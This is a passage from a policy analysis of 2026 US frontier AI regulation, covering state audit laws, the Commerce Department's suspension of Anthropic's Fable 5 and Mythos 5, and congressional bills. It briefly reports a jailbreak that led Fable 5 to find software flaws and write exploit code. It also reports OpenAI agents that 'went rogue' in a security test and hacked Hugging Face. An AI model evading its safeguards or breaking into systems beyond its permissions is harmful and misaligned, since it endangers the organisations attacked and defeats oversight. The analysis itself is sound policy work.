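Federal preemption could stop the move from disclosure to licensing at its first stage. Weak federal tobacco rules displaced stronger state ones, and a weak federal AI law could do the same to Illinois's audit requirement. California's SB 53 gives way to federal law where they conflict, and it already bars the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. ARI accepts preemption only in exchange for a strong federal law, and only on the specific matters Congress regulates.

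The first stage of a path to licensing can also be undone. Belfield built his path on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked before the proposal reached a wider audience in 2025. An executive order is easier to reverse than a statute, but the revocation still counts against Belfield's expectation that early institutions create their own momentum, because the companies did little to defend a duty that gave them no benefit. Drug companies, by contrast, had a reason to support the FDA's fees once the fees brought faster decisions.

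Regulation that advances in slow stages may fall behind the technology. Illinois's audits will begin about two years after SB 53 took effect. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the lead among frontier models would change about 14 times in that period. Drug law took 56 years to move from requiring honest labels to requiring approval. *The California Report* notes that nearly a decade passed between the invention of the modern seat belt and a federal mandate, and that society has a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

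### Is California, then Illinois, a sequence?

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and supporters called it a first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The later laws share much of its design, including the $500 million revenue threshold. New York has added a specialised office and Illinois has added auditors, so the states have moved from requiring developers to publish information toward verifying it.

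Nobody planned these steps as stages of one programme, though, and each state acting alone has tended to move away from licensing. California's governor rejected SB 1047, which required safeguards and audits. The state adopted a disclosure law instead, then dropped the audits that law would have required later. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace the ban with reporting requirements close to California's.

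SB 53 does not schedule a next stage of regulation. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only on which models and developers the law should cover. The law does not require it to assess whether companies' safeguards work or whether the state should require more. A law designed as a first stage would require officials to answer those questions and would set a date or capability level at which stricter duties began.

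None of these American laws brings a state closer to granting or refusing permission to release a model. Auditing would help a later licensing agency by providing experienced people and tested methods, but it could also continue indefinitely under a law that never lets anyone stop a release. The European Union is closer to licensing in substance, because the Commission can evaluate a model and remove it from the market.

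Legislators can also easily give up audits that are scheduled for a future date. California's were due in 2030, but legislators dropped them in 2025 to reduce opposition, before any company had hired an auditor. Illinois could make the same concession before its audits begin in 2028. Repealing them will be harder once auditing firms, insurers and customers depend on the results.

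## June 2026: the US government halts models without a licensing law

In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted new models from two frontier developers, although no American law required developers to get permission before releasing a model. President Trump had disclaimed any licensing scheme ten days before the first restriction.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a voluntary review of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to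 decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This disclaimer covers only powers that might come from the order itself. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one.

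### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic had given the government a preview and cooperated on reducing the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

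The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

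At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national without a licence from accessing either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans and the organisations using Mythos 5 for defence. Customers kept access to Anthropic's older models.

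The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls, gave the fullest public explanation in July. He told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

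### Is using a model an export?

Exporters normally consult published rules to learn whether they need a licence. The Bureau can also tell one company privately, by letter, that it needs one, and had sent such "is informed" letters to Nvidia about sales to China. These letters require no public notice and, according to Kessler, no sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

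Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that using a model counts as an export. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself or its source code. Fable 5 users receive answers without seeing the model's parameters. The Bureau has previously held that potential access is not a release and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

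Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a vast number of questions. But programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. Commerce has a stronger argument about Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the parameters directly.

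Anthropic complied with the order, calling it a misunderstanding. Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew it a week later, so a court may never rule on it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that opponents use to challenge NEPA reviews, so companies have fewer grounds to sue.

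### What Anthropic did to regain permission

Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. By Anthropic's account, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing office, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

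On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to some American organisations. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on who else could have the model.

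Anthropic's side of the bargain went well beyond repairing one flaw. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these two models and future ones. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power.

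### A request to OpenAI

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration used no formal power against the company. OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month. It had expected to stagger the release but had not anticipated that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

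OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations on 26 June. Its executives could not explain how the White House chose them, and told WIRED only that the company had sent a list and received feedback on it (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

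| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Order requiring an export licence | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access | Nobody at first; about 100 organisations got Mythos 5 after two weeks | About 20 organisations |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | 13 days |
| What the company provided | A new classifier, earlier testing of future models and reports of misuse | Previews and the names of its customers |

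### The voluntary review after June

Both interventions came before the 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary review. The GPT-5.6 release still resembled that review, in that the government had access for about a month before the model went to trusted partners. The main difference was that officials approved the partners, whereas under the executive order they only offer to help a developer select them.

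Kessler told the House committee in July that the June order was the current framework and that he expected more rules. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway. A developer can still legally decline the review, but it risks an export order that stops its sales overnight.

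The White House maintains that this is not licensing. Sriram Krishnan, its departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" and said the administration did not pick winners and losers. CNA reported that Lutnick had posted three days earlier that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Krishnan was right that the administration had created no agency or permit system, but both companies had needed officials' agreement for wider release.

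On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It has no legal force, so no agency can fine a company just for abandoning it, though the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deceptive. The accord does not legally bind the government either, so it would not prevent Commerce from sending another letter to any of the companies.

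### Two criticisms and a defence

Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it even worse than drug-style approval. In June the public learned of the jailbreak from the press, the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private. He fears that the White House could punish a developer it dislikes by imposing export controls or declaring the company a supply-chain risk. He objects to the lack of procedure, so a statute that required published reasons and allowed appeals would address much of his criticism.

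*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) described this style of government before the episode. It analyses how presidents regulate the economy with their own foreign affairs, national security and emergency powers. Courts defer heavily to presidents on foreign affairs, and presidents can stretch that deference to cover domestic business. Their own actions are also exempt from the duty to give notice and invite comments, which slows agency rules. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that regulating this way is less transparent, accountable and stable than using a statute or ordinary agency rules. They also expect presidents to do it more as courts scrutinise agencies more closely. The *Loper Bright* ruling adds to that scrutiny.

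*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the idea to the June restrictions. It fits imperfectly because the order to Anthropic came from a department using its own statutory powers. But that department acted without notice, and both restrictions ended through informal negotiation.

Defenders of fast executive action cite urgency, because a jailbreak can spread online within hours while an ordinary federal rule takes many months. A private letter also avoids telling attackers where to look. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His warning about the Bureau's tools suggests that the threat of an order could also persuade developers to accept testing. That depends on the government treating cooperative developers better than others. Anthropic had shared its model before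 release and still lost all the model's customers, so another developer might conclude that cooperation offers little protection.

### Fast, but with little evidence of a benefit

A stop order can work far faster than ordinary regulation. Commerce stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas the FDA took more than ten years to remove ephedra from the market. An approval requirement would have stopped the model before anyone could use it, but only if the testers had found the problem. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the finding that led to the order came from Amazon's researchers.

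The order was also too broad, shutting out Americans when Commerce meant to exclude only foreigners. CEPA argues that it hurt cyber defenders, among others. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes these problems to the lack of a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies. Commerce might, for example, have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique before ordering a shutdown.

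The public evidence suggests that the suspension reduced risk very little. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Several also found the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who saw the Amazon findings agreed that they involved "questions normal defenders would ask AI". Officials may have had classified evidence of a worse danger, which nobody outside government can judge.

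At the invented cost used earlier of $100 million for each month a safe model is delayed, an 18-day suspension would cost about $60 million. If the possible harm is $20 billion, the suspension was worth it only if it lowered the chance of that harm by at least 0.3 percentage points. Suspending one model lowers the chance by much less if attackers can get the same help from eight others. The new classifier and the promise of earlier testing may have done more for safety, but Anthropic could have provided both while Fable 5 stayed on sale.

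The episode did worst on predictability. Neither the executive order nor the letter specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. Anthropic argued that narrow jailbreaks are nearly unavoidable and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases. It has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would rate a jailbreak's severity by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily someone could find and use it. The government could adopt such a scale, though the companies writing it would also be subject to it. Until it adopts some standard, Thierer and Chilson expect unexplained orders to make companies "slow-walk new models", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. Chatham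 House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of foreign governments, which saw Washington reverse itself in less than three weeks.

No public evidence shows that officials favoured one company, but they had ample opportunity to do so. Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI a request, and without a published standard outsiders cannot tell whether the models' risks justified the difference. The finding against Fable 5 came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also competes with it using its own models. For about two weeks, officials also chose which organisations could use the most capable models. Early access helps a software company repair its products before attackers can study them, and gives it a lead over rivals the government left out.

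ARI calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and wants a fair, clearly defined procedure for restricting dangerous models. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statute. Its later draft bill would bar orders like the one the company received. Several members of Congress have written bills that would replace private letters with published rules.

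## The 2026 bills in Congress: audits, waiting periods and stop orders

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had gone rogue during a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* describes a sudden surge of support for federal intervention after the disclosure. Most bills that members of Congress have drafted since June go further than California's disclosure law but stop short of licensing. They differ mainly in who has to act before a dangerous model is halted.

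### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. It began as part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released in June. They later split the draft into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

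The July text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer has also, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

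The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model by the day of release and to tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident is broader than California's and includes theft of a model's parameters and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would probably have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which California's law might not require.

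Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets Commerce's minimum requirements. An outside auditor would check their compliance every year. Developers would send Commerce a confidential summary every three months of the risks from internal use. They would have to register, and could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing that names their main owners. Commerce would not judge the filing, so this is a registration requirement rather than a licence.

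Because each upper tier requires both revenue and spending, a start-up that had spent $3 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and need neither a framework nor an auditor. That helps new entrants, but the start-up's model could be as dangerous as a larger rival's. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to smaller training runs as they began to produce more capable models.

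### Evaluators with a government licence

Very large developers would each have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The yearly auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while the licensed evaluator would also judge whether those promises were good enough, which the California and New York laws leave to the company.

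The evaluator would apply a cost-benefit test, accepting a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is close to the calculation used earlier to compare a gate with disclosure, and it depends on the same unmeasured quantities.

At least every six months, the evaluator would send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a bad finding before Commerce saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether they were adequate. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator would have to report the change within a week.

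The July text does not require the developer to make the repairs. A developer that hires no evaluator, withholds records or misses a report could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no separate penalty for not fixing a weakness. The fine is also modest, since an average model is worth about $3 million a day at the hypothetical cost of delay used earlier.

The evaluators' independence is another weak point. Each developer would choose and pay its own evaluator, and so few companies would need one that losing a single client could badly damage an evaluator's business. The bill tries to counter this by requiring Commerce to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the evaluator reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But victims of a disaster could sue an evaluator only for wilful misconduct, which they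 would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. That protection may draw firms into a new market, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a similar plan, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories. It suggests that with so few, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private market built from scratch.

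The evaluations might also never begin, because the bill sets no deadline for Commerce to license an evaluator. Commerce must write the licensing rules within 180 days, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the duty to hire an evaluator starts up to a year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take on work, so a reluctant department could postpone the evaluations indefinitely.

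### When Commerce could suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk has almost the same meaning as in California's SB 53, including the thresholds for casualties and damage.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the disaster need not be close, so a model that today creates a material chance of a disaster next year would qualify. A court might require a more immediate danger.

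The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing at the Commerce Department, which would have to show "adequate evidence". The Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

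To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. The developer could then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A developer that broke an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

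Anthropic would have had more protection under this procedure than it had in June. Commerce would have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, respond within 14 days to any request to lift it, and send Congress a copy within three days of issuing it. But an 18-day suspension would still have ended before any court could review it, except on a constitutional claim. Commerce would not have had to publish anything until it lifted the order.

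The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have prevented the June letter. Commerce justified the letter by the risks of the model's "dissemination", and could argue that this was a different and lesser ground than imminent catastrophic risk. To end improvised orders, Congress would also need to bar restrictions based on lesser safety grounds.

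On 19 November Trahan proposed revisions that would add corrective orders and have evaluators assigned to developers. Corrective orders could force a developer to make the repairs that the July text leaves optional, and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

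### Waiting periods and a duty of care in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has written two bills that would give the government access to a model before release. The first, the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) from July, would require developers to register their frontier models and give the National Security Agency the parameters at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

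The bill, in the text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), defines a frontier model by its abilities instead of its computing power. It covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This would include a small model with a dangerous skill. But developers would have to test a model before they knew whether the law applied to it, and they could disagree with the government about the result.

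A developer that withheld its model would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale. Waiting 21 days would cost about $65 million at the hypothetical rate used earlier, enough to pay the minimum fine for about 650 days. Complying would be cheaper only if fines were far above the minimum.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and give the government 45 days of access before release. Fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey introduced it with him, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Warner brought it to the Senate floor in late September, but a Republican objection blocked it. He promised to keep trying, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

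Forty-five days of access would achieve little if the government had too few people to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about a plan in which government testers would examine each model but could not block it, and developers could release on schedule if the tests ran late. That plan would constrain developers only as far as the testers could keep up.

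Senate majority leader John Thune, commerce committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a different bill. Their draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, Reuters reported on 11 September. Unlike an audit, a duty of care lets the developer choose its methods and leaves a court to decide whether they were good enough. The negotiators also hoped to let the government block unsafe models, with developers able to challenge those decisions in federal court.

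They had not settled how that power would work, and its effect would depend largely on who had to go to court first. While a case went on, the developer could keep selling its model if the government needed a judge's approval to block it, but the model would stay off the market if the government could block it and wait for the developer to sue. Warner told Reuters that much of the draft was about reporting incidents after they happened, and that Congress could not wait for an incident. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

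The AI Kill Switch Act takes up the idea, which AP also describes, of requiring certain companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems after a breach. Such a rule would make any stop order easier to carry out. By itself, it would do little to protect the public if a company didn't want to use the switch, and the switch could not shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

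Two other proposals are less developed. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the commerce committee, has her own framework.

The table compares the more detailed proposals with a full licence.

| Proposal | If the government is silent | Who can stop a model | On what showing | Appeal |
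|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer releases after publishing its report | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing inside Commerce, then federal court after a final order |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | The developer releases after 21 days | Nobody, under the access rule alone | None; fines apply if the developer withholds the model | No refusal to appeal |
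| 45-day access rule | The developer releases after 45 days | Nobody, under the access rule alone | None | No refusal to appeal |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | The developer releases | The federal government | That the model is unsafe; exact test undecided | Federal court |
| Kill-switch rule | The model stays in use | The developer | A breach | None needed, since the developer decides |
| Full licence | The developer keeps waiting | The regulator, by withholding approval | None; the developer must show that the model is safe enough | Court, if the law provides for it |

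### One uncertain model under three rules

Suppose a developer finishes a model and plans to release it in 30 days. In tests, the model breaks into a simulated power company's network in three of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 3 to 38 percent. Nobody knows how well the model would do against a real company whose staff were defending the network.

Suppose also that the model is worth $100 million a month to its users for a year, or $1.2 billion in all, and that a successful large attack would cost $20 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, the benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of such an attack is below 6 percent. If some testers put the chance at 2 percent and others at 10, the expected harm is $400 million or $2 billion, so reasonable evaluators could reach opposite verdicts.

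Under the FRONTIER Act, if a very large developer made this model, its evaluator would probably know about the tests. An evaluator that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. If it saw such a risk on day 4, Commerce could issue a provisional order by day 8, more than three weeks before the planned release. That order could last until day 53, and a final order could extend the suspension to about day 143, or longer if the Secretary renewed it. If the evaluator thought the danger was serious but not imminent, it would recommend repairs, and the developer could release the model on day 30 without making them.

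A smaller developer would have no licensed evaluator. Commerce might first learn of the result from the public report on day 30, after customers already had the model. An order could still cut off access through the developer's own service, but it could not recall the model if the developer had published the parameters.

In either case the result would depend heavily on the Secretary. A court that reviews an order only for arbitrariness would probably accept a reasoned decision based on mixed evidence. The Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, so hospitals or power companies that feared the model could not force one. The same evidence could therefore lead one administration to suspend a model and another to allow its release.

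Under the 45-day rule, a developer that handed over its model on day 0 could release it on day 45, or on schedule if it had given access earlier. The testers could warn power companies, help the developer improve its safeguards or ask it to start with a few vetted customers, but the access rule would not let them block the release. For that, the government would need another power, such as the export controls it used in June. If the model was safe, the 15 extra days would cost users about $50 million.

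Under a full licence, the model would stay off the market after day 30 without any official having to find it dangerous. The developer would have to show that the chance of an attack was below 6 percent, and three successes in 20 attempts cannot show that. If the true chance was 2 percent, the public would lose $100 million for every month of waiting. If it was 10 percent, the licence would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. A licence that also covered training might have stopped the model earlier, but only if the regulator had predicted this ability.

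### The dispute over state laws

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate the models' use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors narrowed that clause over seven weeks of consultation, and that the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the result.

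The July text overrides state rules for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, including negligence law, and their rules on how people use AI, child protection and government purchasing. The new clause is narrower, but it has no expiry date.

States would lose some existing rules under the bill. Saxena, citing Trahan's office, reports that the areas covered by the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the Act. The bill is stricter than California's law on several points. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most incidents, fines them by the day and requires outside audits.

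The states would lose more in the longer term. The audit clause would displace any state rule on catastrophic risk that requires a developer to obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model. So no state could move from audits to licensing, even if Commerce never licensed an evaluator and the federal evaluations never began. A safer clause would displace state audit rules only once the federal evaluations were running.

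Trahan's November revision would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Developers would have a national minimum but could still face different requirements in different states. Many of them want preemption to avoid that, so the change removes much of what the July bill offered them. Some Republicans may withdraw their support as a result.

The Senate negotiators would also stop states from enforcing laws on certain risks, such as AI help with biological or nuclear weapons. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

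### The new majorities and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau and colleagues. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote, and Cruz said that any committee vote on his bill would have to wait until after the election. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

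The change of majority should help the stricter versions. Trahan would no longer need Obernolte's support to get a bill through the House, and Cantwell is likely to take over the commerce committee from Cruz. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills. But Democrats disagree about procedure, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

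Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass a bill there. President Trump could then veto it. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to favour lighter rules. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans have proposed slowing AI development, but no single bill yet has that many Republican backers.

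Trump might not veto every bill. He has accepted outside auditors in a voluntary accord, and his Commerce Department has stopped a model. He would find it easier to sign a bill with audits, a stop order and broad preemption of state law than one that let states go further. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's CSET told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which asks Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Since none of those aims concerns catastrophic risk, Democrats would probably have to combine their safety rules with some of the president's priorities.

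They could also attach an AI law to a bill that Congress has to pass. Members of both parties are already trying to add limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

The states may act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. If those states pass strict laws, AI companies will have more reason to seek a federal law, and Democrats in Congress will be able to ask for more in return for preemption.

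## The developers' own proposals: capture and new entrants

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind each published a plan for federal rules on frontier models. All three would have outsiders test the most capable models, but they disagree about whether the government should have the final say, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Congress needs advice from developers because they understand their models better than officials do, but they also have billions of dollars at stake in the rules it writes.

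### What the companies asked for

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would turn the state laws of California, New York and Illinois into a national standard, add yearly audits of large developers, and override state rules on the same risks. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, had enough staff, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before release. The office could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and a developer could release its model on schedule even if the evaluation ran late. The developer would have to publish the office's findings and its own response. Three years earlier, Sam Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could revoke licences.

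Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed high safety standards. Anthropic's more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual research and development spending exceeds $1 billion. An independent evaluator would examine each developer's models and publish an opinion of the developer's own risk report. One enforcement option would let an agency fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models or restrict those already in use, but only after a listed failure, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk.

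The comparison with aviation is loose. A manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, but a developer that met the framework's requirements could release a model without waiting for approval.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge first. Developers could pay their own evaluators, who would register with Commerce, as long as the payment did not depend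 on the result. Business Today reports that the bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Developers would provide most of the money, but independent experts would hold a majority of the board seats, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

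The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day. Altman's support is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's blueprint, published six weeks earlier, which would deny the government a veto. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the SEC would oversee the new body. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to an organisation of this kind, but it has no special knowledge of AI.

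### The argument over Anthropic's draft

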